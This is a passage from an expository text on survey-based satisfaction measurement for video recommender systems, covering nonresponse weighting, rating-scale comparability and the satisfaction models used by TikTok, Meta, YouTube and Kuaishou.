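The response head was hard to train because users ignored roughly 49 surveys for every one they answered. Christakopoulou and colleagues discarded ignored surveys at random until they had equal numbers of ignored and answered ones, then rescaled the predictions to match the true response rate. This made training much faster and the predictions more accurate.

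They also limited the weights by clipping the predicted response rates at their 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles were 1 and 3 percent, every weight would lie between 33 and 100, and someone with a 0.2 percent chance of answering would count 100 times instead of 500. Half of the predictions fall outside these limits, so the researchers gave up much of the correction to keep training stable.

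On past data, the weighted model predicted ratings more accurately than an unweighted one for people who were unlikely to answer, and no less accurately for people who were likely to. The researchers then tested both models on live traffic and split the results into six groups by response rate, from below 0.84 percent to 2.6–4.8 percent. "Unsatisfying engagement" fell significantly overall. It fell in almost every group, most where response rates were lowest, but rose slightly in the group with the highest response rate.

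This is the pattern one would hope for, but the evidence has gaps. The researchers could check predicted ratings only against answered surveys, and the few reluctant users who responded may not resemble the rest. The paper does not define unsatisfying engagement, so it is unclear whether that measure also depends on survey answers. Finally, the researchers formed the six groups by first assigning users to random buckets, whose response rates should differ largely by chance. This makes it hard to explain why the improvement was concentrated in those with the lowest rates.

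### Later practice at TikTok, Meta and LinkedIn

Yu and colleagues apply the same correction at TikTok but use a separate network, the survey-submit model, to predict whether a person will answer each type of survey. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the person has answered before. The table compares TikTok's satisfaction model with and without the weights. AUC measures how well the model ranks answers that contain the complaint higher than answers that don't. The last two columns show how far the average prediction was above or below the actual rate.

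| Complaint predicted | AUC, unweighted | AUC, weighted | Average error, unweighted | Average error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't like it" | 0.742 | 0.766 | +6% | −5% |
| Sexual content | 0.753 | 0.781 | +15% | +2% |
| Inappropriate content | 0.785 | 0.796 | +8% | −3% |

In the quarter of cases where the survey-submit model predicted the lowest chance of an answer, AUC for "I don't like it" rose from 0.71 to 0.855. The paper reports no sample sizes or margins of error for this group, even though these are the people expected to answer least.

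The gain from weighting nearly vanished once the engineers improved the network by adding a component that gives more influence to a user's language, region and device. With this component, AUC for "I don't like it" was 0.7720 without weights and 0.7722 with them. Weights affect which groups a model fits best when it cannot fit all of them, so they make less difference when the model already predicts each group's answers well. A platform needs the weights more when it computes an average, because the mix of respondents directly affects the result.

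TikTok also weights survey answers when it measures the effect of a new model. In live experiments, the model trained with weights reduced the share of answers that complained of sexual content by 1.44 percent and the share that called a video inappropriate by 3.53 percent. When Yu and colleagues weighted the answers by the inverse of the predicted chance of submission, the reduction in complaints about sexual content was 3.9 percent. They take the larger figure as validation of their method, but the same survey-submit model supplied the weights for both training and measurement, so any mistake in it would affect both. Weighting the measurement is still sensible, because a new ranking can change who answers as well as what they say.

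At Meta, Bakhshi and colleagues chose weights to make respondents resemble the intended population on traits including age, region, time on the platform and level of activity, rather than only predicting who would answer. After weighting, respondents differed from that population by no more than 0.1 standard deviations on any of the traits used. They also sampled active and less active users separately and trimmed extreme propensities. Meta also corrects its Reels survey for sampling and nonresponse, but still lists bias in how it samples and delivers the survey as a problem to work on.

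A single trait can affect both who answers a survey and how they answer. LinkedIn asked members how likely they were to recommend the app, on a scale from 0 to 10, and calculated the score as the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or less. In the United States, members who were actively looking for a job answered 0.96 percent of the time, compared with 0.16 percent for other members. The job seekers' score was also 22 points higher. If the two groups were the same size, job seekers would give 86 percent of the answers and the raw score would be about 8 points too high.

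Duan and colleagues corrected for job seeking and level of activity, which lowered the American score by about 6.5 points, the German one by about 11 and the Indian one by no more than 2.3. A second method, based on a regression model, gave nearly the same results, but it used the same two traits plus one more, so the agreement is only limited support for the correction. The team also chose the traits that changed the score most, which may not be the ones that bring it closest to the true value. They acknowledge that they do not know how much bias remains, and that finding out would usually require another way of reaching the people who had not answered.

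### When satisfaction decides who answers

All of these corrections assume that people with the same recorded traits are equally likely to answer whether or not they are satisfied. Suppose instead that a platform surveys 10,000 people who are identical in every trait it records. The 5,000 who are satisfied answer 3 percent of the time, perhaps because they are in a good mood, and the other 5,000 answer 1 percent of the time. The platform gets 150 "satisfied" answers and 50 others, so the raw satisfaction rate is 75 percent when the true rate is 50 percent.

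Weighting does not change the estimate here. The 10,000 people are identical in the response model's inputs, and 2 percent of them answered, so every answer gets a weight of 50 and the weighted figure is still 75 percent. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because whether an answer is missing depends on what the answer would have been.

The platform cannot discover the problem by examining its data more closely, since a quite different situation would produce exactly the same data:

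| | Satisfied people answer more | Everyone answers equally |
|---|---|---|
| Truly satisfied | 5,000 of 10,000 | 7,500 of 10,000 |
| Response rate, satisfied | 3% | 2% |
| Response rate, not satisfied | 1% | 2% |
| "Satisfied" answers | 150 | 150 |
| Other answers | 50 | 50 |

A response model could be perfectly calibrated, and the respondents could match the population on every recorded trait, whether the true share was 50 percent or 75 percent. The checks that Google, TikTok and Meta report would therefore give the same results in both cases.

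Including more informative traits in the response model can reduce nonresponse bias. If dissatisfied viewers tend to leave a video early and are less likely to answer the survey, a model that includes how much of the video each person watched will give more weight to the answers of people who left early. The correction is only partial, because the platform would not need a survey if behavior measured satisfaction completely.

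Nonresponse can bias results in either direction. The Google team saw more answers where scores were high, while Duan and colleagues warn that after a redesign, people who dislike the change are more likely to respond. The size of the bias also varies by question. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) estimates it in a large American election survey, using respondents' ratings of the interview as a sign of how willing they were to take part. The correction was much larger for life satisfaction than for a question about whether things had gotten worse. The paper also cites Heffetz and Rabin, who found that conclusions from well-being surveys depend on how hard the researchers tried to reach people. Questions about how people feel may therefore be among those more vulnerable to nonresponse bias.

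Nonresponse bias distorts rankings less when it is constant than when it varies between kinds of content. Suppose that, for every video, satisfied viewers were three times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones. A video that satisfied 50 percent of its viewers would appear to satisfy 75 percent, and one that satisfied 60 percent would appear to satisfy 82 percent. The videos would still be ranked correctly, although the gap between them would look smaller than it was. But if the threefold difference applied only to comedy, and satisfied and dissatisfied viewers of news were equally likely to answer, a comedy clip that satisfied 50 percent of its viewers would score 75 percent and rank above a news report that satisfied 60 percent.

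### Learning about people who do not answer

To find out what is missing, a platform has to get answers from some of the people who would normally ignore the question. The most direct way is to follow them up. In the example with identical people, 9,800 of the 10,000 ignored the survey, and 4,850 of those (49.5 percent) were satisfied. The platform could pick 200 of them at random and pay them enough that nearly all reply. It would then combine the groups in their true proportions:

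0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 49.5% = 50%

With 200 follow-up answers, the result would be accurate to about seven points either way, which is still much better than an estimate that is wrong by 25. The follow-up has to come soon, because an answer given the next day describes a memory of the video. If half of the people contacted ignore the second request too, those who answer may again differ from those who don't, though the problem would be smaller than before.

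A paid panel avoids some of these delays, because its members agree beforehand to answer every question. The platform should invite members at random, because panels that people sign up for themselves can fill with "Professional Survey Takers", as Google points out in a white paper on its own survey product. Random invitation does not remove self-selection entirely, since many people will decline, but the platform knows whom it invited and can compare those who joined with those who refused.

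A panel need not be large to be useful, because the platform can use it to correct its ordinary surveys. Schnabel and colleagues show how with Bayes' rule:

P(answers, given satisfied) = P(satisfied, given answers) × P(answers) / P(satisfied)

The ordinary survey provides both terms in the numerator, and the panel provides the denominator. In the example, the panel would show that 50 percent of people are satisfied, so the response rate among satisfied people is 0.75 × 0.02 / 0.50, or 3 percent. The same calculation gives 1 percent for people who are not satisfied. Weighting by these rates instead of by rates based on traits lowers the estimated share of satisfied people from 75 percent to the correct 50 percent.

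They tried this on a Yahoo dataset in which 15,400 people had given more than 300,000 ratings to songs of their own choosing. About 5,400 of them had also rated ten songs picked at random. The researchers used 5 percent of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate how the chance of rating a song depended on liking it. On the other random ratings, the resulting model had a mean squared error of 0.99, compared with 1.89 for the same kind of model without weights. The gain may be smaller for surveys in a feed. Choosing which songs to rate is a different decision from ignoring a question, and the method assumes that liking affects response in the same way for every person and item. That assumption would fail in the comedy and news example, unless the platform made a separate estimate for each genre.

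Platforms can also vary the reward for answering. Suppose one random group of users gets the usual question and 2 percent answer, 75 percent of them favourably. Another random group gets a small payment for answering, and 40 percent answer, 55 percent of them favourably. If everyone who would answer for free would also answer for money, the people whom the payment brought in were

(0.40 × 55% − 0.02 × 75%) / 0.38 = 54%

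satisfied. Since chance alone decided who was offered the money, the drop from 75 to 54 percent is good evidence that the usual respondents are unrepresentative. It says nothing certain about the 60 percent who still did not answer, though the platform could try a larger payment and see whether the figure keeps falling.

Rewarding people for answering can encourage random answers. Google's white paper describes news sites that withheld an article until the reader answered a question or chose an alternative, such as paying. Those readers had a reason to tap anything, and Yu and colleagues list random answers as an unsolved problem at TikTok. A platform could include a few questions with known answers to estimate how many people answer randomly. Offering no incentive can be worse, because very few people may respond. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley,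 Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a news recommender built for research, which sends its subscribers a weekly survey. The researchers kept the survey short by asking one question for each thing they wanted to measure. Very few subscribers responded, and the team is considering whether to pay them.

A platform that can do none of this can still work out how wrong its figure might be. Suppose a fraction r of people answer and a share s of them are satisfied. The true share of satisfied people is r × s if none of the others are satisfied, and r × s + (1 − r) if all of them are. In the example, these bounds are 1.5 and 99.5 percent, which are too far apart to be useful. For a panel in which 80 percent answer and 60 percent of those are satisfied, they are 48 and 68 percent.

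Narrower bounds require an assumption about how much satisfaction affects response. Let k be the response rate of satisfied people divided by that of everyone else. Then

true share satisfied = s / (s + k × (1 − s))

When s is 75 percent, the true share is 75 percent if k is 1, 60 percent if k is 2 and 50 percent if k is 3. The platform can use a payment experiment or a small panel to get a rough idea of the plausible range for k, which may differ between kinds of content. If the platform would make the same decision at both ends of that range, it does not need a more exact figure.

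## Making answers comparable between people and over time

Even if every user answered every question, one person's 4 out of 5 might not mean the same as another's. Economists use the term "scale use" for the way a person turns a feeling or judgement into an answer. Scale use differs between people and can change from month to month for the same person.

### Why one person's 4 need not equal another's

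People carry habits in how they use rating scales from one survey question to the next. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) list the most studied habits: some people rate almost everything high and others low, and some prefer the ends of the scale and others the middle. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied people who use only a few values of a long scale, and found that education predicts this habit better than income does. Countries' average answers about well-being are also related to the marks their schools require for a pass, so differences in a platform's satisfaction ratings between two countries may partly reflect their grading customs.

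The way one person uses a rating scale also varies. A good mood can raise someone's answers to any question, though part of the increase is accurate if the mood also made the experience more enjoyable. People also rate things against what they have just seen, so a decent cooking video might get a 5 after ten dull ones and a 3 after ten excellent ones, even if the viewer enjoys it equally both times. Some people rate a documentary above the gossip they liked more because they want to look good.

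Adaptation is harder to interpret. Someone who has had a poor feed for a year may rate it higher than a newcomer would. They may have come to enjoy it more, or they may enjoy it no more than the newcomer but have a lower standard for giving a 4. Standards can also rise. *Shifts in subjective well-being scales* describes a person who rates their life 8 out of 10, then has an experience that shows them how much better life could be, and now thinks of it as 8 out of 50. Their rating would fall on a form that still stops at 10, even though their life had not become worse.

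### Bond and Lang's argument

Answers on a five-point scale are ordinal, meaning they give only an order. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that such answers almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average.

Suppose two groups of 100 people rate their feeds. In group A, 50 people answer 3 and 50 answer 4. In group B, 40 answer 2 and 60 answer 5. Each group's average satisfaction depends on how much satisfaction each answer represents.

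| Satisfaction behind answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Average, group A | Average, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps: 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Bigger steps near the top: 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Bigger steps near the bottom: 0, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

Every row keeps the answers in the right order, but group A is ahead in the last one. The usual statistical models don't solve the problem, because they assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and Bond and Lang showed that they can rank the groups only if both curves are exactly equally wide. In nine prominent areas of happiness research, Bond and Lang reversed the standard results by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible. Their tests also consistently rejected the assumption that different groups translate happiness into answers in the same way.

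Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, replied by measuring how unequal the steps between answers are. They asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to space the eleven possible answers along a line as far apart as they had meant them to be. On an index where 0 means equal steps and 1 means that a single step covers the whole scale, the average was 0.17 among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks. About 36 percent said they had meant the steps to be equal. Other methods gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24.

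They then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers. Stretching the scale in some way could reverse the direction of about 60 percent of them, but stretching it no more than people do on average could reverse only about 25 percent, and almost none of the papers' statistically significant main findings. The relative sizes of effects were much less reliable than their directions. A platform can therefore be more confident that a change raised satisfaction than that it raised satisfaction twice as much as another change did.

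The last row of the table scores 0.35 on their index, about twice the average. But a stretching of only 0.12 would make the two groups equal, so group B's lead is fragile. Kaiser and Lepinteur give a simple check for whether stretching could reverse the order, which is to split the scale at every possible point and compare how many answers each group has above the split. Group B has more answers of 5 (60 against 0) and more of at least 4 (60 against 50), but group A has more of at least 3 (100 against 60). If one group were ahead or level at every split, no stretching could reverse the order.

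Other researchers have suggested comparing medians, because stretching the scale cannot change which group's median is higher. That works for groups A and B, but if most answers are 4 or 5, two feeds will often have the same median. Another proposal uses response times, because people tend to answer faster when their feeling is far from the border between two answers. Response times can therefore help distinguish between people who gave the same answer. An app could record them, although a slow answer may only mean that the viewer was watching the video.

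### Measuring scale use with calibration questions

Stretching the scale in the same way for everyone does not allow for differences between people. Benjamin and colleagues measured these differences with calibration questions, which are designed to have the same true answer for everybody. One asked how dark a grey circle was, on a slider from 0 to 100. Others described a situation, such as how well someone remembers things, and asked people to rate it. The main sample was 3,358 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each answered 18 calibration questions and 33 questions about their own well-being.

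The answers fitted a simple model with two numbers for each person:

answer = 60 + shift + stretch × (average person's answer − 60) + error

A person's shift is how much higher or lower they tend to answer than others, and their stretch is how widely they spread their answers. Shifts had a standard deviation of about 8 points, and 95 percent of stretches lay between 0.4 and 1.6. If two people have no shift and stretches of 1.6 and 0.4, they would rate something that the average person rates 80 at 92 and 68, respectively. They would rate something that the average person rates 40 at 28 and 52, respectively.

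Age, income, education and other recorded traits explained only 7 percent of the variation in shifts and 14 percent of the variation in stretches, so a platform can't correct for differences in how people use the scale by adjusting for demographics. When 2,472 of the participants answered the same calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 89 percent of the variation in stretches persisted, but only 55 percent of the variation in shifts did.

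To test the method, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 100 and also to give it in feet and inches. Correcting for scale use raised the coefficient relating the two answers from 0.49 to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. For weight, the coefficient rose from 0.40 to 0.91. The correction barely changed how life satisfaction varied with demographic traits, but it changed several of the results for anxiety.

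The correction is incomplete, because only about three fifths of the differences in scale use were common to all kinds of question. It also works for groups but not for individuals, because even with 18 questions the typical error in a person's estimated stretch was 0.27, while the standard deviation of the estimates was only 0.38. A platform that has trouble getting viewers to answer a one-tap question is unlikely to get them to rate 18 circles and imaginary situations, though it could ask a paid panel.

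### What the simpler methods discard

Platforms mostly use simpler methods. Meta reduced its five-point answers about Reels to yes or no, which it said made modelling easier and the data less noisy. This avoids having to decide how far apart the five answers are, but it discards the difference between a good video and a wonderful one. The cutoff can also change which of two groups appears more satisfied, because one group may have a higher share of yes answers if "yes" means at least 3, and the other if it means at least 4. Generous raters also still say yes more often than strict ones.

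Dropping neutral answers, as Meta did for its question about returning, can make a forgettable video look excellent. If 10 of 100 viewers answer favourably and 90 are neutral, the video scores 100 percent, while one with 60 favourable, 20 neutral and 20 unfavourable answers scores 75 percent.

Centring means subtracting each person's average from their answers. Someone who answers 5, 5 and 4 then looks the same as someone who answers 2, 2 and 1. This is right if the second person is just a stricter rater, but if their feed is worse, centring removes the evidence. Centring corrects for people who answer consistently higher or lower than others, but not for people who use a wider or narrower range of the scale. It also needs several answers from each person, because a single answer always becomes zero. Yu and colleagues report that each TikTok user gets only one survey within a short time.

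Comparing two answers from the same person removes both shifts and stretches if that person's standards stay the same. Kuaishou trains its model on pairs of videos in which one received a better answer than the other, and the training penalty depends only on the difference between their predicted scores. The model therefore learns which video is better but not whether either is good. Li and colleagues do not specify that both answers in a pair must come from the same viewer, and pairs from the same viewer would be scarce. At Kuaishou's rates, someone who watches 200 videos a day answers less than once every 50 days on average, and their standards may change between answers.

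### Ordering one person's feed

A ranker that orders videos for one user needs only the order of that user's own reactions, so that user's 4 doesn't have to mean the same as anyone else's. In principle, comparisons between pairs of the user's answers are enough, as are answers with the user's average subtracted. Even without that subtraction, a user's tendency to give uniformly higher or lower answers doesn't change the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every candidate's score.

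Stretches do matter once the value formula adds predicted satisfaction to other predictions. Suppose two people would both be one point more satisfied with video X than with video Y on a common scale, and Y leads by one point on predicted watch time. If the first person has a stretch of 1.6, X's lead in predicted satisfaction is 1.6 points and X ranks first. If the second has a stretch of 0.4, the lead is 0.4 points and Y ranks first. The formula therefore gives more weight to the satisfaction of people who use the ends of the scale. Shifts also matter when the formula uses a fixed threshold. Under Meta's bonus rule, a generous rater's candidates might all get the bonus and a strict rater's might all miss it, so the bonus wouldn't change the order for either person.

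### Averaging over users to decide a launch

A company testing a new ranking needs to know whether satisfaction rose, which can't be measured with pairwise comparisons. Subtracting each person's average rating during the test would remove any improvement, but the company could subtract their average from before the test instead. Random assignment prevents most of the distortion from different rating habits, because it puts similar numbers of strict and generous raters in both groups.

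It does not remove the effect of stretches, as Benjamin and colleagues point out. Suppose a new ranking makes half of users 5 points better off and the other half 8 points worse off, for an average loss of 1.5. If the first half have a stretch of 1.6 and the second half 0.4, their answers change by +8 and −3.2, and the survey shows an average gain of 2.4. These stretches are extreme, but a milder version of this error could occur if people who use the ends of the scale tend to like the same kinds of video.

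The comparison also fails if the new ranking changes how people use the scale. After six months with a better feed, people may expect more, which would shrink the measured improvement. A company could check for this by having both groups rate the same randomly chosen videos at the end of the test. If the group with the better feed rates them lower, its standards have probably risen. The company still couldn't tell from the ratings whether those people enjoy the videos less or only mark them more strictly.

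A company should also compare the groups at every point where the scale can be split into higher and lower answers. Kuaishou's question has only two such points if "uncertain" counts as a middle answer, so the comparison is easy. In a seven-day test, the rate of "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9 percent in one setting and 0.5 percent in the other, and the rate of "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 percent. Changing the distances between the answers on the scale could not reverse that result among the people who answered.

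Calibration questions are most useful where random assignment is impossible, as in comparisons between countries or years. A platform could not simply calibrate with a standard video instead of a grey circle, because people really differ in how much they enjoy the same video.

### Whose answers count

Even with perfectly comparable answers, a platform has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose 20 heavy users watch 100 half-minute clips a day each, and 80 light users watch five six-minute videos. Ranker A satisfies heavy users with 80 percent of what they watch and light users with 50 percent. For ranker B, the figures are 70 and 60 percent. If every view is equally likely to produce an answer, the overall satisfaction rates are:

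| One vote per | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 75% | 68% |
| Person | 56% | 62% |
| Minute watched | 59% | 63% |

Ranker A does better if every answer counts equally, because heavy users give 83 percent of the answers, but Ranker B does better if every person or every minute counts equally.

Giving one vote per answer, per person, or per minute of viewing are all defensible rules. One vote per answer treats every viewing as equally important. One vote per person gives someone who opens the app for a few minutes as much weight as someone who uses it all evening. One vote per minute comes closest to total utility, and both reward keeping satisfied people watching longer. TikTok's main survey measure uses one vote per answer, dividing the number of "like" answers by the number of all answers. Over a short period, this is close to one vote per respondent because TikTok limits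 how often it surveys each user.

The choice is a value judgement that better data could not settle, and so is the choice of cutoff. A company that counts only answers of 4 and 5 records no improvement when someone's answer rises from 1 to 3. In this example, though, the company could avoid choosing between the rankers by giving A to the heavy users and B to the light ones.

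## Predicting the answers of people who were not asked

People can answer a survey question about a post only after seeing it, but a ranking system must score the 500 or so posts competing for the next place in a feed before the user sees them. The platform would therefore have to predict answers even if every user answered every question. It does this by training a satisfaction model on the answers it has. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using item-level surveys, and several had built models to predict the answers.

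### Building a satisfaction model

Each training example pairs one answer with what the platform knew about the viewer, the video and the situation. Engineers turn the answer into a label, such as 1 for "satisfied" and 0 for anything else. The 2020 system of Christakopoulou and colleagues turns each feature into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a neural network combines the embeddings into a prediction. TikTok's network, described by Yu and colleagues, has three shared layers followed by a separate small network for each complaint a viewer can select.

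For a yes-or-no label, the usual training penalty is the logistic loss:

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here y is the label and p is the predicted probability that the viewer is satisfied. The penalty for a prediction of 0.8 is 0.22 if the viewer is satisfied and 1.61 if not. Training adjusts the network to lower the total penalty over all answered surveys, and a platform can weight each survey by inverse propensity.

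A good model has to rank videos in the right order, which AUC measures, and its predictions have to match actual answers on average, which is called calibration. Calibration matters because the value formula adds predicted satisfaction to predicted likes and watch time. If a model overestimates satisfaction with comedy by 20 percent but is accurate for news, comedy will rank higher in the feed than users' actual satisfaction warrants.

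The main difficulty is that there are few survey answers to learn from. Christakopoulou and colleagues warn that a network with too many adjustable numbers can overfit, meaning it fits the quirks of its few training examples and predicts new ones badly. Engineers compensate for the shortage by reusing what other models have learned from clicks and watch time.

### Borrowing from engagement data

In 2019, YouTube predicted survey answers with a network that also made other predictions. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes small networks, called experts, that all the prediction tasks share. Each task learns its own mixture of experts, so the survey task could use ones trained mostly on plentiful behavioural data. YouTube still used a multitask model for these recommendations in 2026. According to *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task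 Models* (2026), the company added four predictions that play no direct part in ranking, such as whether a person will like a video or subscribe, and the model's existing predictions became more accurate.

Google researchers then used predicted answers to train a recommender instead of only to rank its output. *Driving User Satisfaction via Reward Shaping in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2022) first described the idea, and *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presented a later version. The recommender is trained by reinforcement learning on logs of past sessions, which makes it more likely to recommend items that were followed by a high reward. The reward had consisted of engagement. Only about one in several thousand engagement signals came with a survey answer, so the researchers added a predicted answer for every item. A long viewing with a low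 predicted rating could then receive a lower reward than a shorter one with a high predicted rating. Each recommendation also gets some credit for what the person watches afterward. In live tests, satisfying experiences increased and unsatisfying ones decreased, both by statistically significant amounts.

*SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used predicted survey answers as substitute labels. Its data covered 9,756 users of a short-video platform over one week, with about 6.5 million interactions and 62,026 survey answers, 29 percent of them negative. A satisfaction model was trained on the answers, with the embeddings from an existing recommender kept fixed. This model then scored every interaction, and the main recommender learned to predict both the real click and the estimated satisfaction. The main recommender also sorted each person's past clicks into nine levels of estimated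 satisfaction, so it could treat videos the person probably enjoyed differently from those they probably regretted opening.

SAQRec put the video a person had clicked at the top of a list of 100 candidates in 36.4 percent of cases, compared with 33.7 percent for the best competitor. In a seven-day test on Kuaishou, time spent watching rose by 0.124 percent per user, and positive reactions rose by 0.333 percent relative to negative ones. These results show that estimated satisfaction helps predict clicks, but they are weak evidence that viewers were more satisfied, because neither test used survey answers as its outcome.

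### Meta's User True Interest Survey model

In January 2026, Meta announced a much smaller addition to an existing ranker. The main model for Facebook Reels already predicts many actions, and the User True Interest Survey model is a thin layer on top that takes those predictions as inputs. In its simplest form, such a layer would be

P(match) = σ(a + b₁ × P(like) + b₂ × P(share) + b₃ × expected watch time + …)

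where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The survey answers only have to determine a few coefficients, which is feasible with the thousands of answers that Meta collects each day. Some coefficients can be negative, so the layer might learn that a high predicted chance of a comment makes an interest match less likely. Meta also added new features describing the viewer's behaviour and interests and the content of the video.

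Compared with Meta's earlier rules for guessing interests, precision rose from 48.3 to 63.2 percent, recall (the share of true matches that the method finds) from 45.4 to 66.1 percent, and accuracy from 59.5 to 71.5 percent. Together these figures imply that viewers called about 39 percent of the surveyed videos a match. For every 1,000 videos, the results were therefore roughly:

| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
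|---|---|---|
| Videos labelled as matches | 369 | 411 |
| Labels that viewers confirmed | 178 | 260 |
| True matches missed | 215 | 133 |

The earlier rules were a weak baseline, because labelling every video as not a match would have been right more often, 61 percent of the time. The new model is clearly better than that, although viewers disagreed with more than a third of the matches it identified.

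Meta adds the model's score to the final value formula and also uses it earlier, when finding candidate videos. The score reorders each person's list of interests, which determines where the system looks for candidates, and Meta trains some of the models that find candidates to imitate this model's predictions. An error in this small model can therefore keep a video from being considered at all. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

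### Kuaishou's EASQ

Li and colleagues wanted Kuaishou's ranker to learn from each survey answer as it came in, without waiting for engineers to retrain a separate satisfaction model. The ranker already updates continuously from behaviour, but views far outnumber survey answers and would outweigh them if the two were simply mixed. Their system, EASQ, therefore uses a separate set of parameters for the answers.

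The ranker turns the features x of a viewer and a video into an internal representation W₀x, where W₀ is a large grid of numbers. EASQ uses low-rank adaptation to add a much smaller component, BAx, where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. If W₀ had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it would contain a million numbers. If B had 8 columns and A had 8 rows, they would contain 16,000 in total. A small number of survey answers can adjust the smaller component more reliably than W₀.

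Two branches of the network use the sum W₀x + BAx. Of the weights in this sum, the ranking branch's errors in learning from behaviour can change only W₀, and the satisfaction branch's errors in learning from survey answers can change only A and B. Each branch therefore benefits from what the other has learned but cannot overwrite it.

The satisfaction branch trains on pairs of videos with different answers. If ŝ⁺ is its score for the video with the better answer and ŝ⁻ its score for the other, the loss is

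−ln σ(ŝ⁺ − ŝ⁻)

The loss is 0.85 if the branch scores the better video 0.3 points below the other, and it falls to 0.31 once the branch scores the better video 1 point above the other.

So far, the answers affect the ranking only through BAx. EASQ strengthens their influence with a version of direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on people's choices between two responses. The usual method rewards a model for favouring the chosen response more strongly than a frozen earlier copy of the model did. A frozen copy would soon be out of date at Kuaishou, so Li and colleagues use the satisfaction branch in its place. With y⁺ and y⁻ as the ranking branch's outputs for the two videos, and s⁺ and s⁻ as the satisfaction branch's, the loss is

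−ln σ(0.1 × [ln(y⁺/y⁻) − ln(s⁺/s⁻)])

This loss changes only the ranking branch, and it falls as that branch favours the better-rated video more strongly. The viewer's actual answer determines the direction of the push, and the factor of 0.1 keeps the satisfaction branch from changing its strength much. Suppose y⁺ is twice y⁻. The push towards the better-rated video is proportional to 0.517 if the satisfaction branch scores that video four times as high as the other, and to 0.483 if it scores them equally, a difference of about 7 percent.

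Training minimizes a weighted sum of the behaviour loss and these two losses. When Kuaishou ranks videos for users, it uses the ranking branch's score and discards the satisfaction branch's. Meta can adjust its survey model's influence by changing a weight in the value formula, but Kuaishou has to change the loss weights and retrain the ranker. Offline performance improved as Li and colleagues raised the weight on the preference loss, then declined when they raised it too far.

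The EASQ paper compares EASQ with its own reimplementations of earlier methods, testing how well each method's ranking of videos matched survey answers. EASQ ranked a well-rated video first in 47.7 percent of cases in one part of the app and 51.1 percent in another, compared with 46.9 and 48.1 percent for SAQRec. Removing the low-rank component reduced EASQ's performance the most. The paper does not report the size of the test set. In the first part of the app, all the hit rates for SAQRec and one other method are exact multiples of 1/32, which suggests that some of these comparisons are based on very few users.

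The live test ran for seven days on 5.1 percent of the main traffic:

| Change compared with the existing ranker | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Likes | +0.497% | +0.243% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied answers | +1.601% | +1.692% |

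Survey results and engagement both improved, so Kuaishou did not have to give up viewing time to get more favorable answers. Li and colleagues interpret the longer viewing as a sign of sustained value, but a week is too short to establish that.

### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth

One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual survey answers, though it could do better in certain cases. Such predictions account for only 4 percent of the variation in answers. They can still be useful, because a ranker has to choose a good video from many, which does not require predicting each answer accurately.

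Suppose that predicted scores and reported satisfaction both follow bell curves, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. If their correlation is ρ, a video with a predicted score of z will have an average reported satisfaction of ρ × z. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is 1.54 on average, so picking the video with the highest predicted score out of ten gives

expected gain = 1.54 × 0.2 = 0.31 standard deviations of reported satisfaction.

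If half of all videos would satisfy the viewer, choosing this way raises the chance of a satisfying one from 50 to about 62 percent. The gain grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.4 | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.51 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 3.04 |

With ten candidates, raising the correlation between predictions and viewers' answers from 0.2 to 0.4 helps about as much as increasing the number of candidates to 500. Meta's published figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 between its model's yes-or-no labels and viewers' answers, compared with about 0.14 for the earlier rules.

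The gain of 0.31 standard deviations is relative to picking a video at random, which no platform does. If engagement scores already had a correlation of 0.15 with satisfaction, switching to a satisfaction model with a correlation of 0.2 would add only 1.54 × 0.05 = 0.08 standard deviations. Platforms also add the satisfaction prediction to a formula with many other terms instead of ranking by it alone. This helps explain why live tests tend to change survey answers by a few percent or less.

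The correlation also has to hold among the candidate videos for a single user. A model could reach a correlation of 0.2 across all users just by recognizing who gives generous ratings, and it would be useless for ordering anyone's feed. Platforms can rarely check this, because few users answer questions about several videos. Yu and colleagues instead tested whether TikTok's model ordered each user's videos in line with that user's likes, shares and favourites. The average AUC within a user was about 0.72, so the model does more than identify generous raters, but this test again uses engagement as the ground truth.

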